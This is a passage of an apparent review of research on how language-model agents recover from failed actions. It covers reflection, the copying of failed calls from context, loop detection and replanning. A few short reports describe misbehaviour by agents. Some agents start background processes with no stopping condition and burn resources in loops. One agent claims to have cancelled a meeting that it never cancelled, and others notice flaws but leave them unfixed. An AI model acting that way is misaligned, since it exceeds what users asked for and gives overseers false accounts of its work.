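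The extra attempt could explain the whole difference. Reflexion's one retry raised GPT-3.5 from 67.1% to 76.4%, fixing about 28% of the failures. If another retry had fixed the same share of the remaining failures, the score would have reached about 83%. It would probably have fixed fewer, because the remaining problems were harder. So the critics may have helped a little, but they also required about three times as many model calls. *MAR* doesn't show whether the critics made repeated errors less common, because it didn't count them.

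The replication also shows that an agent can repeat an answer that is right but marked wrong. One HotPotQA question asked what kind of magazines *Woman's Era* and *Naj* are. The agent answered "women's interest magazines" five times, and the program rejected it each time because the expected answer was "fortnightly women interest magazine". On another question, the program rejected "Stone Brewing Co" because the expected answer was "Stone Brewing". The agent then looked for a different answer and ended with a wrong one, so reflecting on a wrong outcome signal can lead an agent to replace a good answer with a bad one.

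### Does a reflection change the next attempt?

Bai and colleagues counted how often agents exactly repeated a failed attempt, which is a narrow measure of repeating a mistake. In their replication with GPT-4o-mini, some of the agents wrote a reflection after each failure, but a random draw decided whether they could read their reflections before the next trial. In ALFWorld, these agents exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in 37.6% of trials when they could not see their reflections and in 10.9% when they could. In HotPotQA, the rates were 20.0% and 4.9%.

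This is good evidence that reflections make an agent behave differently, but different behaviour seldom led to success. Across all the conditions in ALFWorld, including agents that never saw their reflections, 137 of the 704 attempts with a new sequence of actions succeeded (19%), and none of the 304 exact repeats did. In HotPotQA, only 6% of the changed attempts succeeded. An agent that looks at a shelf before opening drawer 1 has changed its sequence, but it may still be making the same mistake.

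A reflection can also keep an agent pursuing the wrong approach. In ALFWorld, the agent that always read its reflections stopped improving after the third trial, at a 76.1% success rate. An agent whose reflections were hidden about a quarter of the time reached 81.3% after six trials, though this difference could be due to chance. Still, an agent that occasionally ignores its reflections could find a solution that they would have led it away from.

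Bai and colleagues built a method around this idea. After each failure, a language model lists several possible approaches and decides how many of the remaining attempts to give each. In one WebShop task, the agent had bought a make-up foundation in the requested shade, but the purchase had failed. With five attempts left, the model assigned three to trying a different product, two to checking the current product's options, and none to repeating the same purchase. The agent succeeded on its next attempt. Across three models and two environments, the method beat plain retrying by 1.6 to 17 percentage points.

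People seem better at making this kind of change. In *TEC* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), 46 people and several simple agents answered the same 58 questions by searching the web, with a written reflection after each failed trial. The best agent, which used GPT-4o-mini, answered 58.6% of the questions correctly on the first trial, about the same as people did (56.6%). Within five trials, people recovered from 74.5% of their first failures and the agent from 50.0% (12 of 24).

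As people retried, their search queries moved further in meaning from the original question, while the agents mostly reworded theirs without changing the meaning. When asked who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes", one person answered with Gertrude Niesen, realised that they had misread the question and found the right singer on the second trial. An agent controlling a web browser stuck with Niesen for three trials and succeeded only on the fifth. *TEC* tested only GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B. It had no agents that retried without reflecting, so it can't show whether the agents' reflections helped.

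Reflection had a clearer benefit in *RMSWeb* (2026), which collected successful web episodes for training. A teacher model guided up to four further attempts at more than 1,500 tasks that had failed in the first round. With reflections between attempts, 33.6% of the tasks reached two successes, versus 20.9% without them. Both conditions had the same number of rounds, so extra attempts do not explain the difference.

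In *RMSWeb*, as in Reflexion, the diagnosis comes after the episode. The program then turns it into a short guide and inserts the guide into the context at every step of the next attempt. These reminders could help with the problem seen in CircleCat, where the agent had the right advice in a long document but acted on it too late. The *RMSWeb* experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reminders from that of the diagnosis.

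An agent can also get better at recovering from a mistake while still making it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at episodes in which an agent recovered from one error and then made another. Agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the first, compared with 56.8% of all later errors. Part of this difference may arise because some types of error are always easier to recover from. But the difference also suggests that counting repeated errors alone will miss some learning.

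### Recent models in unfamiliar games

Most of these experiments used older or smaller models. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 new text games whose rules the agent has to discover. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the agent get promoted, but working hard does not. The agent can't rely on what it already knows about offices, so if it improves from one episode to the next, it has probably learned something from playing.

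Agents played either five or ten consecutive episodes of each game. The paper's measure of learning subtracts the average score in the first few episodes from the average in the last few. For a game with ten episodes, this is

(y₈ + y₉ + y₁₀)/3 − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/3,

where yₜ is the average normalised score in episode t.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience between episodes. The table shows three: starting afresh each time, reading the full record of earlier episodes, and reading Reflexion's lessons.

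| Memory | Kimi K3, average score | Kimi K3, gain | Claude Opus 5, average score | Claude Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Full record | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |

Here, reflection clearly did more than provide another chance. Each score is for a single episode, so extra attempts don't raise it automatically, and the agents without memory did not improve. The measure is also noisy. Opus 5 without memory dropped 5.1 points, presumably because of chance or differences between episodes, since an agent that remembers nothing can't get worse through experience.

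The contrast with the trick-question experiment makes sense because each episode of these games reveals facts that the agent didn't have before, and a written lesson can make those facts available in later episodes. In that experiment, the models had the rules from the start but failed to apply them, so a reflection could mostly only restate them.

Agents did not always do better by writing lessons than by keeping the full record. With Kimi K3, the full record gave a higher average score than Reflexion, and with Opus 5 the two were about equal. Li and colleagues argue that a lesson can preserve a wrong conclusion after the evidence against it is gone. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, an Opus 5 agent using another method, EvoTest, saw one combination fail and wrote a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

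Knowing the rules was also not enough to play well. In a game about running a haunted inn, an agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but it filled them without planning ahead, so a later guest had no safe room. Weaker models sometimes didn't learn the rules at all. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini kept picking dishes by their position on the menu and ignored the king's earlier reactions.

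Giving the agent more freedom to check its work seemed to help. With the same models, Li and colleagues got better results from OpenCode, a general coding agent that can review earlier feedback, run calculations or test a plan before it acts. Opus 5 gained 21.3 points with OpenCode, compared with 11.6 with Reflexion. OpenCode differs from the other methods in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. But the result is consistent with the failures in Four in a Row and Othello, where the agents needed to calculate the consequences of a move and tried to do it in words.

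On these games, Opus 5.5 in OpenCode had a higher average score than the best human player (61.0 to 53.5) but a lower peak (80.1 to 84.3). Li and colleagues report that people tried more varied strategies and repeated actions less. Agents tended to settle on a strategy that partly worked and stop looking for a better one.

Recent models also have trouble using feedback in professional work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents a series of related assignments, and they must pass each one before starting the next. Across 17 combinations of models and agent software, feedback and a chance to revise raised the completion rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points. The best system passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed the full series of five in 23.3% of cases.

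Agents also seem to leave some problems unfixed after noticing them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined agents on 100 research tasks and found a pattern labelled "Uncorrected-SelfAware" in 82% of Claude Sonnet 5's attempts and 84% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The label apparently means that the agent recognised a flaw but did not fix it.

### When a saved lesson causes mistakes on new tasks

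A lesson from one task can do harm in another. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong lesson could return after someone deletes it. For example, the Reflexion agent that failed to use a desk lamp wrongly concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. If it saved that as a general rule, it would look for lamps first in later tasks, and some of those attempts would succeed anyway. When the agent later read its records to extract new lessons, it might see successful episodes that began with a search for a lamp and write the same rule again, even if someone had deleted it.

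One experiment tested whether saving lessons is worthwhile. Agents wrote guidance for each task from records of earlier tasks, then either discarded it after the task or kept it for later ones, depending on the version. The table shows the success rates (%) on new tasks, with plain ReAct for comparison.

| Model | Environment | ReAct | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
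| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Discarding the guidance worked better than keeping it in all four cases. With Llama-4-Scout, an agent that kept the guidance did only about as well as one with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next still did much better than ReAct when it kept its guidance, perhaps because it wrote better lessons or was better at ignoring bad ones.

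These results show that saved lessons can lower success rates, but they don't show that agents repeated the same errors. The paper's evidence for repetition is an association between earlier and later lessons, which could also arise if a model tends to write the same kind of lesson. The same caution applies to *DeepEdu-F*, where 73 of the 142 failures resembled at least five later ones.

Some lessons do last. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent retried 185 tasks it had previously failed, three times each. Learned lessons raised the share it solved all three times from 9.7% to 18.9%.

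An agent that keeps only records of what happened avoids saving a wrong conclusion. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested three models in three environments, and agents that read records of earlier episodes beat agents that read saved lessons in seven of nine cases. But those records can include failed actions, and an agent may copy what it sees in its context.

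## Why can seeing a failed action make an agent repeat it?

Language models tend to copy text from their context, and a ReAct agent's context includes every action that failed. After the agent has opened drawer 1 and found it empty, the words "open drawer 1" stay in the context for the rest of the episode. They make the agent more likely to write the same action again, even though the empty drawer is a reason to look elsewhere.

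In very small models, seeing the words of a failed action raises the chance of repeating it much more than a warning lowers it. Larger models also do worse with failures in their context, but the direct measurements of this effect come from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

### Measuring the pull of a failed action

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how recording a failed action changes the probability that a model writes it again. Let c be the context before the action, a the failed action and e the error message that follows. The corrective gain is

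G = log π(a | c) − log π(a | c, a, e).

The second context adds the action and its error message to the first. A positive gain means this record made the agent less likely to repeat the action, as developers intend, and a negative gain means it made the agent more likely to repeat it.

Adding the record does two things at once, because it puts the action's text into the context and also reports that the action failed. Gumaan separates these effects with a neutral message n, "Call recorded", which doesn't reveal whether the action worked:

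effect of the text = log π(a | c, a, n) − log π(a | c)

effect of the failure message = log π(a | c, a, e) − log π(a | c, a, n).

The two effects add up to −G, where G is the corrective gain. Suppose an action has a probability of 2% at first, 10% after the neutral message and 12% after the error message. The text then contributes log 5, or 1.61, and the error message contributes log 1.2, or 0.18, so the corrective gain is −1.79. These values are in nats because the logarithms are natural, and an increase of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

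Gumaan tested six small models in ToolShed, a simulated office with 12 tools for jobs such as looking up a contact or writing a file. Gumaan made the failed calls by changing correct ones according to fixed rules, such as replacing "find_contact" with "find_contacts" or writing a date in the wrong format. Using the models' own mistakes would have given larger models rarer and harder errors than smaller ones.

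The table gives the gain and its two parts in nats. The last column shows the probability of the failed call before and after the failure, when the only options are that call, the correct call and two other wrong calls.

| Model | Corrective gain | Effect of text | Effect of failure message | Repeat probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 |
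| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 |

The gain was negative for every model. On average, the record raised the log-probability of repeating the whole call by 17.4 nats, or 1.03 nats per token. That multiplies the probability of each token by about 2.8. (A difference in log-probability gives a ratio of probabilities, although Gumaan calls it a factor in the odds.) The probability of the whole call rises by a factor of about 35 million, which is possible only because these exact calls were extremely unlikely to begin with.

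The repeat probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average, so the failed call went from an unlikely choice among the four to the most likely one in several of the models. Gumaan also checked what each model would write if it always picked the most likely next token. Before the failure, no model would have written the failed call. Afterwards, the models would have copied it word for word 19% of the time on average, although Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never would have.

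The text accounted for 83% of the total effect. In ToolShed, the failure message made the models slightly more likely to repeat the failed action, perhaps because an explanation of the error names the tool and the argument again. Gumaan found a similar gain per token when three of the models had to repair faulty Python programs. The interpreter's error message made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but this effect was far too weak to offset that of the text.

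### Why the words matter more than the warning

Gumaan attributes the effect to the way language models copy earlier text. Previous research had identified parts of these models, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the text the model has just written and raise the probability of whatever came next. When an agent writes "open drawer", such a mechanism would find the same words earlier in the context and raise the probability of "1", which followed them. This explanation fits the measurements, but Gumaan did not look inside the models to confirm it.

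Copying also makes the correct call more likely, because the two calls share most of their tokens. The correct call's log-probability rose by 4.3 nats on average, but the failed call's rose far more, which left the correct call 13.1 nats further behind.

If the text causes the repetition, changing the message should have little effect and removing the text should have a large effect. The table shows how much each change to the record affected the log-probability of repeating the failed call, compared with the ordinary record.

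| Change | Effect in nats |
|---|---|
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.20 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| Description of the failure instead of the call | −13.22 |

The first two effects are too small to distinguish from zero. A better explanation of the error made almost no difference, while a second copy of the call made things worse. The description kept the tool's name and the error type but left out the call. Even a bare note that the first attempt had failed worked slightly better than the full description, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from diagnosing the error well.

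These measurements used planted mistakes, so they may not apply to mistakes an agent makes itself. A probability can't exceed 1, so an action that starts at 50% can gain at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, of log probability. The large gains in the first table are possible only for calls the model was very unlikely to make. An agent's own mistakes are usually actions it found likely, and the effect on those could be much smaller or even reversed.

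### Deleting, describing and blocking failed actions

Gumaan therefore let an agent make its own mistakes. Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 ToolShed tasks, with up to six steps each, and always chose the most likely next token. Gumaan varied only how the program running the agent handled a failed step. "Exact repeats" are the share of failed actions identical to an earlier failed action in the same episode. "Loops" are the share of episodes in which the agent repeated an action and ran out of steps. All figures are percentages.

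| Treatment of a failed step | Exact repeats | Loops | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error message | 31 | 29 | 42 |
| Keep both, with an instruction not to repeat | 24 | 17 | 58 |
| Delete the step | 80 | 67 | 33 |
| Describe the failure instead of quoting the call | 16 | 8 | 33 |
| Keep both, but block the failed string | 8 | 12 | 42 |
| Describe the failure and block the string | 7 | 4 | 33 |

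Deletion did worst because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. An agent that always writes the most likely next token will do the same thing whenever it reads the same context. If the program deletes every trace of the agent opening drawer 1, the agent will open it again, and the program will delete that step too.

The figure of 80% is close to the highest possible, because the first failure in an episode can't be a repeat. An agent that fails at step 2 and makes the same call through step 6 has five failures, four of them repeats. The shares of solved tasks and loops also add up to 100%, which suggests every episode either succeeded or got stuck in a loop.

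Most agents could stop repeating the failed action if the program chose their words with some randomness. An agent that gave the failed action a probability of 60% would have a 78% chance of trying something else at least once in its next three attempts (1 − 0.6³). Gumaan did not test agents with this randomness, so the result for deletion applies only to deterministic agents and, more weakly, to agents with very little randomness.

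The same comparison qualifies the claim in the paper's title. The agent repeated itself far less when it could see the failed call and error message than when it saw no trace of the failure. The record therefore helped it change course after its own mistakes, though less than a record without the call's exact words did.

Blocking prevents the agent from finishing a string that has already failed. Once the agent has written all of that string except the last token, the program sets that token's probability to zero. The agent can still start the call in the same way and correct the ending. Some exact repeats remained (8%), all of them badly formed calls or ordinary prose that the program could not read as calls.

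Fewer repeats did not lead to more solved tasks. With blocking, the agent solved ten of the 24 tasks, the same as with the ordinary record. With descriptions, it solved eight, although one passage in the paper states that success rose. The agent solved the most tasks, 14, when it was instructed not to repeat failed calls, but the instruction's effect on repeats was small enough to be due to chance. Gumaan doesn't have an explanation for the higher success rate.

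One task shows why blocking did not help. The agent had to save the result of a unit conversion to a file, but it wrote the content as a small piece of code instead of plain text. With the ordinary record, it made the same faulty call five times. With blocking, it still wrote the content as code but added fragments of the error message as an extra argument. These fragments made the calls different, so hardly any counted as repeats.

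The agent also had problems that no change to the record could fix. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose when it should have called a tool. For example, it announced that it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it. This is a limitation of a model with half a billion parameters, and a better model might make more use of the steps it saves by not looping.

### Why did deletion help in ALFWorld?

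In ALFWorld, deleting failures had the opposite effect. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, stopped Qwen3-8B agents a quarter or half of the way through an episode and edited their context. They then compared each agent's success with that of an agent that continued from the same state of the house, with the same number of actions left, but with its context unchanged.

Deleting the latest failed step raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. These figures come from different sets of episodes, because deleting two failures requires an episode with at least two. Agents in those episodes may often have been in a loop already, and would have had more to gain.

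The timing of the deletion could explain the contrast with ToolShed. Gumaan's program deleted each failure immediately, so the agent returned to the exact context in which it had made the mistake. In ALFWorld, the researchers edited the context only once, and the agent may have visited other places since its last failure. Those later steps would have stayed in the context and made it different from the one that led to the mistake.

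The researchers also tested the reverse by adding failed actions that had left the house unchanged. One added failure lowered success by 4.3 to 4.7 points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length lowered success by 0.9 to 2.3 points for one step and 5.6 to 5.9 for three. Across all versions of the test, the failures lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

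This is good evidence that the record of a failure can harm an agent even when the failure itself did not. It comes from a larger model than any of Gumaan's and from a widely used environment. But the harm was modest, and when the researchers added three steps, most of the harm came from the longer context. They also measured success, not repetition, so the agents may have failed in new ways.

### Does a clean context make retries better?

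Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that developers should clear a failed attempt from the context before the agent tries again. In Yang's model, an attempt has T steps and succeeds only if every step does. Each step fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ on later attempts, because the failed attempt has contaminated the context. The chances of success are then

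p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ on the first attempt and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ on each later one,

and the chance of succeeding within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹].

Yang applies this to a coding agent from Verdent, tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The agent solved 76.1% of the problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. To match the actual 81.2%, p₁ has to be 0.113. If each attempt has eight steps, an error is then 7.1 times as likely at each step of a retry as at each step of the first attempt.

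The close match does not support the model, because Yang chose its one adjustable number, p₁, to fit the only result being explained. The result could also have a simpler cause, which is that the problems left after the first attempt are mostly the hard ones.

Yang's own figures show how large this effect can be. USEagent, another coding agent, solved 33.2% of its problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 86.7%. Yang attributes this gap to differences in difficulty between problems. But applying Yang's formula to these figures gives a chance of success that falls from 33% on the first attempt to about 7% on each retry, even though the retries had no contaminated context. A drop calculated this way can therefore come from either contaminated context or differences in difficulty.

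Yang also proves that a clean restart is always better than a contaminated one, assuming that contamination makes errors more likely and that clean attempts are independent of each other. A deterministic agent violates the second assumption because its second clean attempt is a copy of the first, as in Gumaan's deletion test.

### Wrong observations that broke up loops

An experiment with a mechanical puzzle suggests that changing the context can help even if the new information is false. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, asked GPT-4o to open a simulated lockbox with four moving parts within 20 steps. Whether one part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent has to work out these rules by trial and error.

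Zenkri and Brock sometimes told the agent the opposite of what its action had done. With accurate reports, it opened the box in 23.3% of trials. When they reversed 40% of the reports at random, its success rate rose to roughly two thirds, about 2.85 times as high. At higher rates of false reports, its success rate fell. They ran 30 trials at each rate.

Loops showed the reverse pattern. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop when a sequence of at least three actions appeared twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were accurate, and the rate was about 26% lower when 40% of the reports were false. They suggest that when an agent keeps reading the same report after a failed move, nothing prompts it to change what it does. A false report changes the context, so the agent may try another part.

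This is a correlation across noise levels, and it can't explain the whole gain. At the best noise level, more than half of the trials still contained a loop, so some agents must have looped and opened the box anyway. The false reports may also have helped by making the agent's moves more random, which could be enough to solve a puzzle with only four parts.

A test with a real robot gave weaker support. OpenAI's o1 opened the box in eight of ten trials whether it was given camera images, images with depth information or an exact description of the parts. It needed 11 steps to reach that rate with ordinary images and 15 with the exact description, so the input affected its speed but not its final success rate.

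The puzzle results also fit poorly with the idea that the message hardly matters. When Zenkri and Brock changed only the reported outcome, GPT-4o behaved very differently. In Gumaan's much smaller models, a change to the message had almost no effect. Perhaps larger models respond more to the outcome and less to the wording of the action, but the tasks differ in too many ways to settle this.

### What follows for reflection and step-wise feedback

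None of these experiments compares episode-level reflection with step-wise feedback, so their consequences for the two approaches are a matter of inference.

Step-wise feedback normally leaves failed actions in the agent's context. It can also add to the problem, since an assessment such as "opening drawer 1 again was a waste because drawer 1 is empty" mentions drawer 1 twice more. But the effect of these mentions can't be overwhelming, because self-guidance reduced loops in ALFWorld with models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. An assessment also gives the agent new text to work from, and it may suggest another place to look.

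If copying is the main problem, feedback should name the next action to try and avoid quoting the failed one. "Try the desk" would be safer than "don't open drawer 1 again". The program could also replace failed actions with short descriptions during the episode, which would remove the text the agent might copy but still record that something went wrong.

A reset removes the failed actions, so the agent can no longer copy them, but it also restores the agent's starting context. A deterministic agent in an unchanged environment would then repeat the entire episode unless the reflection led it to act differently. This fits the earlier finding that ALFWorld agents exactly repeated a failed sequence more than three times as often when they could not read their reflections.

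The reflection alone must therefore change the agent's behaviour, and its wording may matter for the same reason as in step-wise feedback. In the desk lamp example, "use the lamp at desk 1" gives the agent a useful action to copy. Quoting the failed attempt to use the lamp at desk 2, or including a copy of the whole failed trajectory, would bring back the text that the reset had removed.

### Does the effect hold in larger models?

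Gumaan's results suggest that the pull toward repeating a failed action gets weaker as models grow. In the SmolLM2 family, the corrective gain rose from −23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to −13.9 at 1.7 billion. Almost all of the improvement came from the larger model copying the text of the failed action less, while the effect of the failure message hardly changed.

This trend comes from three models in one family. Across families, size predicted the gain poorly. For example, Qwen3-0.6B had a much more negative gain than the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero gain at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives values from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan rejects the 37.6 billion figure as a prediction.

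Most of the evidence on larger models comes from reasoning problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it and asked for a new solution. The wrong solutions came from three of the stronger open models. The table shows percentage accuracy on 13 hard problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Model | Nothing added | One wrong solution added |
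|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy here, and none on some of the other competitions. Size alone does not explain the difference. Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, but the wrong solution lowered its accuracy almost as much as Qwen3-8B's.

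Cheng and colleagues also found evidence of copying in a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. After reading a wrong solution, the models produced new ones that were closer to it in structure than their usual solutions were. Telling the open models explicitly that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect, just as a clear warning was not enough in Gumaan's tests.

Reasoning before each answer may protect a model in some tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that models become more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and that larger models without extended reasoning are no less affected. When Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering, the effect disappeared, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 results above, but the two studies showed the models different kinds of errors.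 In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the errors came from previous turns, while Cheng and colleagues gave the models a wrong solution to the problem they were about to solve, which offered much more to copy.

Models can also loop within their own reasoning, without taking any action. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports loops in 92% of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model on a test called LoopBench, compared with 76% for a 14-billion version and 67% for a 32-billion one. All three were trained on outputs from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on outputs from a later version of R1 looped in only 23% of responses, so training can matter more than size. *The cognitive companion* (2026) cites a related finding by Pipis and colleagues that small models trained this way loop more than the models whose outputs they were trained on.

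Errors in their context can still mislead recent commercial models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on spatial puzzles with and without wrong answers in their earlier turns. The correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.52 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. It should have been high if being able to solve a puzzle protected a model from the wrong answers. Models could therefore fail even on puzzles they normally solved with confidence.

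The agent results for such models are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report in *The Cost of Failure* that GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of ALFWorld episodes without a failed action and 33.3% of those with one. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 78.1% and 27.8%. Hard tasks cause both more failed actions and more failed episodes, so these gaps don't show that the failed actions did harm by staying in the context.

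This effect seems small in the strongest models. In the unfamiliar text games described earlier, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 improved when they read the full record of past episodes, including failures. If copying failed actions were a serious problem for these models, the full record should have made them perform worse.

The other result is that agents can now complete longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) measured task length for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, by how long people take to do the same tasks. In METR's original results, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The new tests include much longer tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are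 still improving exponentially. An agent working on a long software task is likely to see many failed commands and tests.

An agent that regularly got stuck after failed commands would seldom finish a long task. As a rough illustration, suppose that a task involves 50 failed commands and that the agent has the same probability q of getting permanently stuck after each one. Its chance of finishing is at most (1 − q)⁵⁰, so an agent that finishes half of such tasks must have a q of no more than about 1.4%.

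An agent that finishes a long task may still have repeated a failed command several times before recovering. The software around the model may also have helped it finish by shortening the context, detecting loops or adding randomness. According to Newsroom America, models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. On such tasks, an agent may get no clear message that an action has failed.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that many newer models no longer fall into the repetitive text of older ones, but that agents with access to email and chat can still loop through long exchanges that use up resources. The agents also started background processes with no stopping condition in response to harmless requests. In these cases, the agent may not see any failed action, so removing failures from its context would not help.

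## Can an agent change its strategy before the episode ends?

An agent can change its strategy during an episode if a program detects that the agent has stopped making progress and prompts the model for a new plan while steps remain. ReflexGrad works this way, combining frequent small corrections with an occasional diagnosis. In the May 2026 version of *ReflexGrad*, GPT-5 solved 88.1% of 134 ALFWorld tasks with the method and 46.3% without it, with one attempt at each task and no worked examples.

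Nobody has tested whether its rule for choosing when to replan matters. According to the paper's own figures, ReflAct also did better with a smaller model, using one worked example and about a tenth as many model calls.

### How can a program tell that an agent is stuck?

*Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) describes an agent that has to put a clean mug on a coffee table. The agent wrongly decides that the mug is in a cabinet. It opens cabinets 1, 2 and 3, then cabinet 1 again, and fails when its 55 steps run out.

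The simplest way to detect a stall is to count repeated actions, but that would be slow to catch this one. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that reminds the agent after five identical tool calls in a row, but any change to a call resets the count. The program in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reacts within three repetitions of the same call. It first warns the agent, and if the agent makes the call again, it pauses and asks the user.

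A sliding window also catches an agent that alternates between two drawers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a loop as any pair of steps i < j with

aᵢ = aⱼ and j − i ≤ W,

where W is the length of the window. The drawback is that some repetition is sensible. A coding agent that edits a file, runs the tests, edits the file again and reruns the same tests would also count as looping.

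None of these rules catches an agent that keeps trying new versions of a bad idea, such as the one in Gumaan's experiment that added scraps of the error message to the same faulty call. Some programs therefore also look for a lack of progress. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026) treats a coding agent as stuck if its commands keep returning errors, if it edits one file too many times, or if it reads many files without editing any. *LocalLSTC* (2026), which operates a computer through its screen, looks for repeated signs of no progress while the agent's subgoal stays the same, and counts three such stalls in a row as a failure.

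### The switching rule in ReflexGrad

In ReflexGrad, a language model scores the agent's progress from 0 to 10 after every step. Before each action, the agent reads a written policy, which is a short set of instructions.

The model refines this policy every three steps. The technique comes from TextGrad, which improves a prompt by having a model criticise the result and propose a change to the wording. The proposal is written advice, called a "textual gradient" by analogy with the gradients used to train neural networks. In one example from the paper's first version (November 2025), an agent that needed a pan had only looked around the room. The advice was to go to likely places such as the stove burners, and the agent found the pan there.

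If the agent stalls, the model instead reviews the recent steps, names the assumption that caused the trouble, and writes a plan of one to three subgoals. Let sₜ be the score at step t and cₜ the number of steps left in a pause that follows each new plan. The program then does one of the following:

- Pause refinement, if cₜ > 0.
- Diagnose and replan, if cₜ = 0 and the last five scores, sₜ₋₄ to sₜ, are all below 4.
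- Refine the policy on the usual schedule, otherwise.

A rule based on the average score worked less well because a single very bad step could trigger it. For example, scores of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 0 average 3.8, although only one is low.

When the plan ρ, the refinement g and the existing policy π conflict, the program follows a fixed order of priority:

ρ ≻ g ≻ π.

The developers first tried blending conflicting advice, but this produced instructions to try something and also its opposite.

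The pause protects a new plan from refinement for five steps. An agent told to search somewhere else will often score badly until it finds something. Without the pause, these low early scores led the next refinement to move the policy back towards the approach that had just failed.

The scorer receives only the task, the latest action and the observations just before and after it, so it may give similar scores to a fifth visit to drawer 1 and a first visit to drawer 5. The rule can interrupt a sensible search and can also miss a loop in which some steps look useful, such as picking up a mug and putting it down again.

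The paper estimates that the scorer wrongly marks 3% of steps as progress, which restarts the count. If these errors are independent, a five-step stall will trigger a diagnosis on time in about 86% of cases (0.97⁵).

### The tomato and the keychain

In one of the paper's example episodes, the agent has to heat a tomato and put it in its place. After a run of low scores, the program diagnoses the stall, and the agent then completes the task. The trace shows only four low scores before the diagnosis, although the rule requires five.

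The same discrepancy appears in a second example, where the agent has to examine a keychain in the light. It tries the kitchen light and an overhead light, and its first four steps score 2, 1, 1 and 1. At step 5, the program correctly identifies that ceiling lights don't count and that the agent needs a desk lamp. The agent then searches the bedroom, the study and the guest room. The lamp is in the dining room, and the episode ends before the agent gets there.

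Both traces may omit a fifth score. They may also be simplified accounts rather than logs, since an ALFWorld game normally takes place in a single room.

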